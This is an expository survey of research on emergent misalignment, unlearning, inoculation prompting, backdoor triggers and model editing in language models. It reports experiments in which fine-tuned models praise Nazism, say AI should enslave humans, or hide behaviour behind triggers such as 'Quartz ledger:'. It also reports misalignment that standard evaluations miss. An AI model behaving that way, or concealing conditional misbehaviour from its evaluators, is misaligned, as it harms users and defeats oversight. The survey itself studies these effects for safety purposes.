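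The difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it matters more when people can access the model's weights. The Center for AI Safety proposed that the public use the unlearned model, while approved virologists use the unrestricted one through a controlled service. If users can only send prompts, suppression that withstands prompting may be enough, but it is not enough when anyone can download and train the weights, or when a person has a legal right to have their data erased.

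The strict definition has a weakness when the target is a capability. A model trained without the records that contain a person's postcode wouldn't know it, but knowledge of dangerous virology isn't confined to particular documents. Rinberg and colleagues point out that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless pieces, and *SHRED* found that the forget documents don't contain everything the questions ask about. A method could therefore produce a model that fully meets the strict definition, by matching one that had never read those documents, and still knows the virology.

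## Why can training on a narrow task change behaviour elsewhere?

Unlearning usually does the most damage close to its target, but fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that seem unconnected to the training. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which a model trained to write insecure computer code also gave hostile and dangerous answers to questions about other subjects. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first reported it in February 2025 and published the later account in *Nature*.

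### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the reply consisted only of code with a security flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, while the original model rarely wrote insecure code.

The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and for coherence, so that nonsense would not count as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave violent advice. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

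These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) points out that the original rate was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance.

Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code isn't enough.
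- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. So the code itself isn't enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly did the reverse. They still refused openly harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

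Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the training examples matters more than their content. A programmer who supplies flawed code without mentioning the flaws is careless or malicious, while one who supplies the same code for a security class is being helpful.

### Old bird names

The same thing can happen without any harmful content. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. On subjects unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as though it were the 19th century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

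The telegraph and the bird names belong to the same period, so the model seems to have learned something coherent, though unintended, rather than suffered random damage.

A simple calculation suggests why. Let D be the training examples. Let A be the hypothesis that the author lives in the 19th century, and B the hypothesis that the author is modern but uses old names for birds. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

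Both hypotheses predict the bird names about equally well, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The result therefore depends on the second ratio, and ordinary text contains many 19th-century authors but hardly any modern ones who write in a 19th-century style only about birds. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but its loss doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses either. The loss covers only the bird names, so a model can lower it by writing in a 19th-century style on every topic or by changing only the names.

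The insecure code examples similarly fit both an assistant that is harmful in general and one that is harmful only when it writes code. If the user asked for flawed code, an ordinary helpful assistant would write it too, so training is less likely to change other behaviour. Experiments that force a model to be harmful only in code suggest that ordinary training more easily produces a model that is harmful in general.

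### Refusals that fall together

Developers sometimes want a model to stop refusing requests in one area, for example so that a medical chatbot can discuss medicine. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could do this without affecting other areas. They collected a model's own refusals on one subject and used negative preference optimisation, the unlearning method described earlier, to make those refusals less likely. The training data contained no harmful answers.

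The table gives refusal rates for Mistral 7B, from the study's 2025 preprint. The target was a category called "safety", which the researchers built from prompts in general safety tests.

| Subject of the request | Before (%) | After unlearning (%) | After unlearning with a retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
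| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

Refusals about cybersecurity and bias fell about as much as those in the target category, while the model's MMLU score fell by only about a point. When cybersecurity was the target, the effect spread much less to other categories. Cybersecurity refusals fell from 67% to 6% and safety refusals fell from 94% to 64%, but refusals about bias barely changed.

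The retain set contained refusals from the affected subjects and some harmless conversations. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that it largely restored the lost refusals. It did so for cybersecurity in this model, but it restored less than a third of the lost refusals about bias. Ordinary fine-tuning with a retain set did better, bringing refusals about bias back to 96%. The retain set also covered the same subjects as the tests, so the results don't show whether refusals would recover on a subject the developer forgot to include.

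The subjects on which the model refused less often tended to be those it already represented similarly to the target. In an early layer of the original model, the direction for "safety" resembled the activity on all the other subjects, while the direction for cybersecurity mainly resembled the activity on safety prompts. However, "safety" is a very broad target, and a model that complies with more harmful requests isn't quite misaligned in Betley and colleagues' sense. They found that such models don't volunteer hostile answers.

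### A persona in the model

The most influential explanation of emergent misalignment comes from OpenAI. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) begins by showing that many other kinds of training also produce the effect. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after learning to give bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or one of several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

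Reinforcement learning on a narrow task also changed behaviour elsewhere. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, so training supplied only a score, with no bad answers to copy. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned a role such as a "bad boy" persona. Because a score conveys little information, the researchers suspect the training drew on something already present in the model.

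To look for it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then added each feature's direction d to the activity h of the original GPT-4o,

h′ = h + αd,

with the strength α adjusted to keep the answers coherent. Ten features had the strongest effects. Adding one of them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

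The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. On this account, a model learns many kinds of characters from its original training text. Some of them are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening them lowers the loss when the model is trained on bad advice. These characters also have other habits, which then appear in answers to unrelated questions.

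In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this in four open models. Models trained on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, while those trained on good advice about the same subjects almost never did. Adding a single feature to the internal activity of one of the well-behaved models raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the increase wasn't a general result of disturbing that activity.

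This is good evidence that such features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes misalignment through them. When Vetter and colleagues added features, those whose activity had risen more during training produced no more misalignment than the others. In two of the models, subtracting the feature that produced the most misalignment did not reliably undo the effects of training.

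Nadaf tested the link more directly in Qwen2.5-14B. He had the untrained model read identical answers after an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activity gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions throughout training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the result shows that the training depended on them, not that the narrow and broad behaviours can be separated.

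It is also unclear where the personas come from. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material produced misalignment at a rate of up to 10.8%. Questions and answers based on random pages produced less. Perhaps the web pages strengthen a villain persona without making the assistant speak as a villain, while the questions and answers connect that persona to the assistant.

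Training on text written by people can also cause broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers readers had rated worst caused broad misalignment, and those rated best caused it to a lesser degree. A malicious persona doesn't readily explain the second result. Some of the change may occur because further training weakens what a model learned earlier about how to behave, whatever the new examples contain.

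### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues against the idea that the model switches to a generally evil character. The paper examines whether anyone could have predicted before training which questions would get harmful answers.

Let h(x) be the original model's activity at the end of prompt x, and let c be the average of h over the training prompts. The distance of a new question from the training data is

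d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c).

The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers calculated it for 822 questions from real chatbot users, then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data. In all 12, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

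The correlation is weaker for individual questions than it sounds, because Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the result from the best layer, although many other layers gave similar results. In the three sets of bad advice, the nearby questions tended to be open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. That can't explain the result for insecure code, where they found no such tendency.

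Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards.

The form of the training examples also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while trying to keep the content the same. In one dataset of odd but harmless tastes, an answer expressing a fondness for badly played recorder music became a function that returns the same sentence. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, but the rewriting sometimes changed more than the format. Turning the insecure code into advice added a remark dismissing a safer version as "unnecessary fussiness", though the original examples contained no comment.

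Betley and colleagues had seen a similar effect of prompt format. They trained GPT-4o on number sequences that another copy had produced when told to be evil, leaving that instruction out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same layout as the training prompts. Asking the insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template also made misaligned answers more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

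If one persona were behind every case, models trained on different bad data should change in the same direction. Li and colleagues compared these directions of change in Olmo-3.1-32B. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical-advice model cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

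They also instructed four models to act evil without training them. Averaged across the models, the correlation between harm and distance from the insecure code was then close to zero. But the results varied widely, and Olmo's correlation was −0.66, close to the figure after fine-tuning. So the contrast between fine-tuning and an evil persona holds in some models but is doubtful in at least one.

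The findings rule out a single evil direction that explains everything, but Wang and colleagues had not proposed one. They found several persona features, and models trained on different data misbehaved in different ways. Training on insecure code led to more talk of control and violations of privacy, while training on bad advice led to more harmful recommendations. Nadaf found that three independently trained models shared a direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, but all three were trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues also found high similarity between models trained on advice, so their results are compatible with Nadaf's.

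### How reliable are the measurements?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on the risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned. About 40 good examples seemed to reverse this, and the model stayed well behaved when the risky training resumed.

Much of the apparent recovery was due to response length. The good answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. Length does not explain the original misalignment, which they reproduced. Their evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, but it is a reason for caution about other quick fixes. For example, Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment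 from GPT-4o.

Nadaf's results raise a doubt about the original comparison between insecure code and the version that users had requested for teaching. When he trained Qwen2.5-14B on each, the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the teaching version 4.5–8.0%. At the first training step, insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the teaching version did, but ordinary chat data pushed harder than either. Implied intent may matter less in this model than in GPT-4o, or its effect may be too small for these tests to detect.

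*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic replication so far, and it supports the basic finding that narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere. The researchers trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training, and tracked whether the models had simply become less capable. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so the overall rate is a poor description of what the training changed.

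### What "broad" means

Distance and personas may describe two parts of the same change. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one adapter, which adds

b(aᵀx)

to a layer's output for input x, where a and b are fixed lists of numbers. The list b determines what the adapter adds, which could be something like a persona. The number aᵀx determines how much of it each input receives, as the share s did for a ROME edit. Suppose that aᵀx is 1 for a typical training prompt, 0.7 for a request for personal advice and 0.1 for a request to translate a sentence. The request for advice then receives 70% of the change and the translation 10%. In a real model the later layers complicate this, and different training data can produce a different b as well as a different a.

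The model may represent a coding task and a question about ruling the world alike, as requests to an assistant whose character shapes the reply. If training on insecure code changed that character, it would affect both replies, even though the two subjects seem unrelated to a person. Side effects described as "broad" are therefore far from the training task as people classify it, but may often be close to it in the model's own representation.

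Cosine distance captures that closeness only roughly. Li and colleagues found that adding a random token or two to the end of a question could change the harm score a great deal, and cosine distance predicted almost none of this variation. It predicted the changes caused by paraphrasing little better. A direction fitted to the harm scores of other questions predicted both kinds of change moderately well, so the spread was not entirely random.

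A locality test can therefore be misleading if researchers decide which questions are unrelated by their subject. After training on bad medical advice, a remark such as "I am bored" could be closer to the training data than a request to translate a medical leaflet.

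## Can training be forced to change only the intended behaviour?

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning covers only the training examples, but a developer can add a second term that penalises changes in the model's behaviour everywhere else. One group of researchers used this method to test whether a model could learn to give bad medical advice while keeping its old behaviour on other subjects.

### Bad medical advice and nothing else

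They first used ordinary fine-tuning to train a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but also gave harmful answers to about 40% of general questions.

For the second attempt, GPT-4o rewrote the medical examples as close parallels in other fields, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. Training then minimised

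J = mean over medical examples of −log p(y | x) + λ × mean over parallel examples of D(p, p₀).

- x is a medical question and y the bad answer to it.
- p stands for the probabilities that the model in training assigns, and p₀ for those of the original chat model.
- D is the KL divergence between the two.
- λ sets how much the second term counts.

The second term is a KL penalty. It keeps the probabilities of the good and bad financial answers roughly unchanged, rather than teaching the model to give good financial advice.

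This worked. The model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and harmful answers to general questions 0% of the time. It worked even when the trained change was just a steering vector, a single list of numbers that the model adds to its activity at one of its 48 layers. The vector is the same for every question, so it can't limit the bad advice to medical questions by itself. The later layers must respond to it differently when the question is medical.

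The penalty had to be strong, though. With a smaller λ, a model could also score 0% on the general questions, but it became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained change. Training had still produced the general change, but too weakly to show in the score. Models trained with a larger λ did not become broadly misaligned under the same scaling, and the researchers used these models for their comparisons.

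### Why ordinary training doesn't find the narrow change

A narrow solution therefore exists, and the researchers asked why training prefers the general one. They compared the two on efficiency and stability.

An efficient solution reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. The researchers scaled each trained change by a range of factors and measured the resulting loss on the medical examples. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. For its size, the general change also moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, on both medical and general questions.

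To measure stability, they mixed noise into the trained numbers x:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, 0.8 of x remains. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

They then continued training a narrow model on the same bad medical advice, without the penalty. The model reverted to the general solution and became broadly misaligned.

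We should expect some of the difference in loss, because the general solution only had to fit the medical examples, while the narrow one also had to satisfy the penalty. The reversion is more informative because it shows that small steps which improve the fit to the medical examples lead out of the narrow solution, so the penalty was keeping the model there. But the researchers continued training on the same bad advice, so unrelated later training might not have the same effect.

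### The cost of an imperfect condition

One of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrowly harmful model needs something like an "only if medical" condition, which will sometimes fail. These failures raise the training loss sharply because the loss depends on the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the training answer.

Suppose a generally harmful model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5. Its loss is 0.69 on every example. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6 when its condition works, for a loss of 0.51. In 5% of cases the condition misses, the probability drops to 0.01, and the loss is 4.61. The narrow model's average is then

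0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.72,

which is worse than 0.69, even though the narrow model does better on 19 examples out of 20.

A reader objected that there is no reason for the condition to misfire, because language models are very good at recognising medical questions. In doubtful cases, the model could treat the question as medical, and that wouldn't lead it to say it would invite Hitler to dinner.

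The objection seems right about ordinary training, where every question is medical and a loose condition therefore doesn't raise the loss. When the penalty is applied, a loose condition makes it large, because the financial examples closely resemble the medical ones. A strict condition that sometimes misses a medical question could therefore explain the narrow model's higher loss, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training doesn't produce a loose condition.

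Other readers thought the general change might just be easier to learn. A model can become harmful everywhere by shifting its character, but to become harmful only under a certain condition, it has to connect a feature of the question with a kind of answer. The reader who raised the objection suggested that training reaches a good version of a simple policy sooner, while a complicated policy works badly for a long time first. The discussion didn't settle which explanation is right.

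### Adding good examples

A simpler remedy is to mix good advice on other subjects into the training data. In the medical experiment, the model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Harmful general answers fell to 0% only when the bad advice was diluted 1 to 12, but by then the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

They also tried training repeatedly on very few examples. A rank-one adapter could stay narrow with about four examples, and a rank-32 adapter with 15 to 25. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their harmful answers in Mandarin.

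Good examples did much better in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025). The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures come from training on bad medical advice, and the last comes from a separate test in which the model had to learn algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped.

| Training method | Harmful general answers (%) | Harmful medical answers (%) | Swapped operators, correct (%) |
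|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19.8 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 1.6 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| 5% random good examples added | 4.4 | 52.0 | 28.5 |
| 5% selected good examples added | 1.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| "Evil" direction added during training | 0.2 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| "Evil" instruction added during training | 9.8 | 52.5 | 34.6 |

To select examples, the researchers scored each one by

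s = (L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + a small constant),

where L_bad is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on the example and L_good the loss of a well-behaved model. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer, so becoming misaligned would be costly. They also left out refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

The swapped-operator task is the closest test here to teaching a model that 222 + 222 = 555, because the model must give new answers to sums it already knows how to do. The KL penalty stopped it from learning them at all, because the penalty applied to the training examples themselves and pulled the model back towards its old answers on the questions where the answers had to change. In the medical experiment, the penalty applied only to other subjects. A developer using such a penalty for a narrow edit therefore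 has to know which questions the edit should not affect. Each score in the table comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

A model that rarely gives harmful answers to general questions may still give them more often when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

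They found a larger effect after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25.0% when it had to write its answers inside a code template. With only 20% code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%. Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate was 0.41% with the template and almost zero without it.

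Betley and colleagues had earlier found that training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the user in the training examples requested the code for teaching. In these experiments, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data still looked harmless on standard questions, but they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties, so nobody has shown that the narrow medical model would stay harmless if asked a general question in a medical context, such as what it would do as ruler of a world run by hospitals.

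### Explaining the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts but not the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then removed the instruction for testing. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in capitalised Spanish, with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without that instruction, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

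The researchers think the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. If it raises the probability of a bad answer from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss drops from 4.6 to 0.7 before training begins, which leaves less for the weights to learn. In an experiment that supports this explanation, they taught a model to write in capitals under the name Alice and in Spanish under the name Bob. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculations only after this training.

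When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was placed before insecure code in training, models still wrote insecure code but almost never became broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. The effect was weaker in Kaczér and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, where the instruction only halved the rate of misaligned answers for medical advice.

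Some of the effect may have little to do with the instruction's content. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes models that learned to show a trait only when the training prompt was present, even if that prompt was irrelevant. In the test on bad medical advice, a prompt about a chess player partly suppressed the broad misalignment. Inoculation prompts also suppressed the bad medical advice, which the researchers wanted the model to keep giving. When they rephrased the prompt in many ways so that the model couldn't rely on fixed wording, most of the bad advice came back, and the broad misalignment was only slightly lower than without inoculation. Each result comes from one training run.

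It can also be hard to predict which prompts will bring the unwanted behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training to inoculate models against data that would otherwise have taught them to identify as Hitler in replies with a certain format. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never identified as Hitler. But the training instruction brought the persona back almost every time, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often did too.

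Inoculation also can't teach a model a better behaviour to replace the one it suppresses. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculation rarely led models to correct a user's false claim.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes an unwanted concept from the model's activity while it trains. If d is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, the activity h becomes

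h′ = h − (d · h)d.

While the concept's direction is removed, strengthening the concept can't lower the loss, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. The developer stops removing the direction after training. The method requires the developer to identify the concept beforehand, and it helps only if the model can learn the wanted behaviour without that concept. In Nadaf's similar experiment it couldn't, so removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice.

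*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with several other methods in nine tests. One test trained a model on bad advice about extreme sports, written in French, with the aim of teaching it to speak French without making it misaligned. On average, CAFT and a KL penalty both gave a worse balance between teaching the intended behaviour and preventing the unintended one than the best alternatives did, and the KL penalty came last among the existing methods. These averages had wide uncertainty.

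This ranking is consistent with the medical result. A model trained to speak French should do so on every subject, so a penalty on changes to other subjects hinders the training. In a narrow edit, the penalty is used to prevent those changes.

Riché and colleagues propose a method that works like inoculation prompting but replaces the instruction with an adapter. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. The basic version created no new triggers in their tests, perhaps because the first adapter, which a trait could become tied to, is gone when people use the model. But it retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting.

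### Why do triggers hold?

Models learn secret triggers easily, which is odd if they have trouble learning a condition like "only if medical". *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes models that agree with whatever answer the user suggests, right or wrong, if the prompt begins with a set phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, they answer about 88% of the test questions correctly, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the trigger.

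The condition can also depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned the books. About 5% of the training examples met the condition, and another 5% narrowly missed it.

Near misses push a model to learn the condition, because replying with Voldemort quotations everywhere would raise the loss on those examples. The KL penalty in the medical experiment had much the same effect.

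But near misses aren't always necessary. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on bad medical advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the reply between a pair of tags. The trained models gave misaligned answers to general questions 12.2–22.8% of the time with this instruction and at most 1.0% without it. Misalignment from training on risky financial advice was harder to contain, appearing in 21–40% of answers with the instruction and 6–16% without it.

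In ordinary training, the models' harmful behaviour came to depend on an instruction about tags but not on the subject of medicine, although every example was medical. One possible reason is that the instruction was identical in every example, which makes it easier to detect than a subject. Another is that the instruction made each harmful answer begin with a tag, so the first few characters already marked the reply as the harmful kind. Saxena argues that the models responded to the meaning of the instruction, because rephrased versions still produced misaligned answers 10–11% of the time. However, the rephrased versions named the same tags, so the models may have recognised those.

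Mechanisms a model already has may also make a trigger easier to learn. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with triggers that make them switch language. They looked for the ten attention heads (separate units within attention layers) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for the language of ordinary output. Their reported overlap scores correspond to three to six shared heads. If the model can already switch between languages, training only has to connect the trigger to that switch. Similarly, a model that can already play a villain may only need to learn when to do so.

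That would also fit the results from Dubiński and colleagues, whose models were harmful on many subjects, not just fish or code, when a trigger was present. A trigger can limit when a change applies without narrowing the change itself.

### Leaving the concept alone

With an external memory, the developer builds the condition separately and leaves the original weights unchanged. The simplest version is retrieval, which puts the new fact into the prompt. It often did better than weight editing in benchmarks. Other versions replace part of the model's computation when a question seems to match a stored edit.

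SERAC, introduced by Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits outside the model. A classifier determines when an answer should change, and a small second model generates the new answer. The two are trained separately, and neither needs access to the large model's weights, so the same stored edits can be used with several models.

GRACE, from Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, works inside one layer. Each stored edit consists of a key k, a value v and a radius r. If h is the activity entering the layer, then

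output = v if the distance from h to the nearest key is less than r, and the layer's usual output otherwise.

When a new edit falls close to an old one with the same answer, GRACE enlarges the old edit's radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the old radius and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. A larger starting radius makes an edit cover more rewordings, but also more unrelated questions.

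Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, instead copy one of the model's MLP matrices, W, and edit only the copy, W′. For a question with activity a, the model uses the copy if

‖a(W′ − W)‖ > t,

that is, if the two matrices would give sufficiently different results. Training keeps this difference large for edited questions and small for unrelated ones, and the threshold t is the smallest value found among the edits.

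Wang and colleagues tested these approaches on LLaMA 2 7B with ZsRE questions. DEFER is a method similar to SERAC. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFER | 1 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| DEFER | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
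| WISE | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GRACE and WISE did not change any of the unrelated answers tested, even after 1,000 edits, whereas every weight-editing method in the same comparison changed some. The tradeoff for GRACE was that its edits failed on nearly all paraphrases. WISE's edits worked on most paraphrases, but WISE lost about a fifth of its edits.

These scores don't include portability, which is difficult for an external memory. *PRISM Edit* (2026) points out that the behaviour of GRACE and WISE on a new question depends largely on how well it matches the stored entries. "Which river flows through the capital of France?" may not resemble the stored question about the capital closely enough. Mitchell and colleagues trained SERAC's classifier to recognise some follow-on questions, but the small second model then has to do the reasoning. SERAC also uses only one edit per question,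 so a question that depends on two edits would probably get at most one of them.

The lorry problem is harder still, because it doesn't state the sum 222 + 222 explicitly. A memory that matches only the bare sum would leave the answer at five lorries.

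## Are more capable models harder to edit?

Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems more capable than the models in most of these experiments, so it matters whether edits hold less well as models improve. The argument is that a system which checks its beliefs against each other will find a forced exception and drop it. What that predicts depends on what "capable" means:

- Size: a larger model isn't automatically a more consistent one, so edits should become less stable only if size also brings better reasoning.
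- Knowledge: a model that knows more about a subject has more facts that conflict with a false claim, so the claim should be harder to implant.
- Reasoning at length: a model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice a conflict, so edits should fail more often.
- Awareness of the edit: a model that knows its developers changed a belief could distrust that belief without finding any contradiction.

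### Size

Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs taught through synthetic documents were no weaker in larger models. They taught six false claims, two of them egregious, to Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On open questions, the beliefs were about as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. They were stronger in larger models on multiple-choice questions and when the models had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the most capable in the study, showed the same trend after training on conversations instead of documents. The researchers suspect that larger models generalise better from a small amount of training. However, they developed their method on Llama 3 70B, which then gave some of the best results. They can't tell whether that model is easier to change or the method suits it better.

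Ordinary fine-tuning can also work on large models. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports reliable edits with little loss of general ability in Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. ROME and AlphaEdit are harder to use on large models because the matrices they need take more memory and computation. Doubling the length of the keys quadruples the number of entries in C and makes inverting it about eight times as much work.

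The evidence on side effects is mixed. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the 8B model's estimates for unrelated statements changed less than the 3B model's did. But after training on the cake claim, the 8B model's estimates for related statements fell by 0.02, while the 3B model's rose by 0.27. The larger model's change was narrower, which improves locality but reduces portability. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

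Zhang and colleagues, who traced errors through a graph of facts, report that errors persisted over longer distances in larger models and that the smallest model was the most resistant to them. But the overall share of correct answers that flipped did not rise steadily with size. It was 37.7% in the 2B model, 52.4% in the 9B, 33.6% in the 27B and 21.3% in the 31B, which comes from a different family. The tests also covered only facts that each model could already recall, so a model that could recall more was tested on different questions, perhaps about facts it recalled less reliably.

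Broad side effects can occur in small models too. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found that narrow harmful training could make even a model with 0.5 billion parameters broadly misaligned, and that the effect occurred across many sizes and three model families.

### Thirteen models compared

The widest comparison is *KnowledgeSmith*, in which Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) edited 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They changed facts in biology, history, economics and physics, such as the year scientists discovered the structure of DNA. For each subject, they made changes at three levels, from broad concepts to specific details, using between one and 10,000 examples. They conclude that large models need more examples than small ones to take up a change, but preserve other knowledge better.

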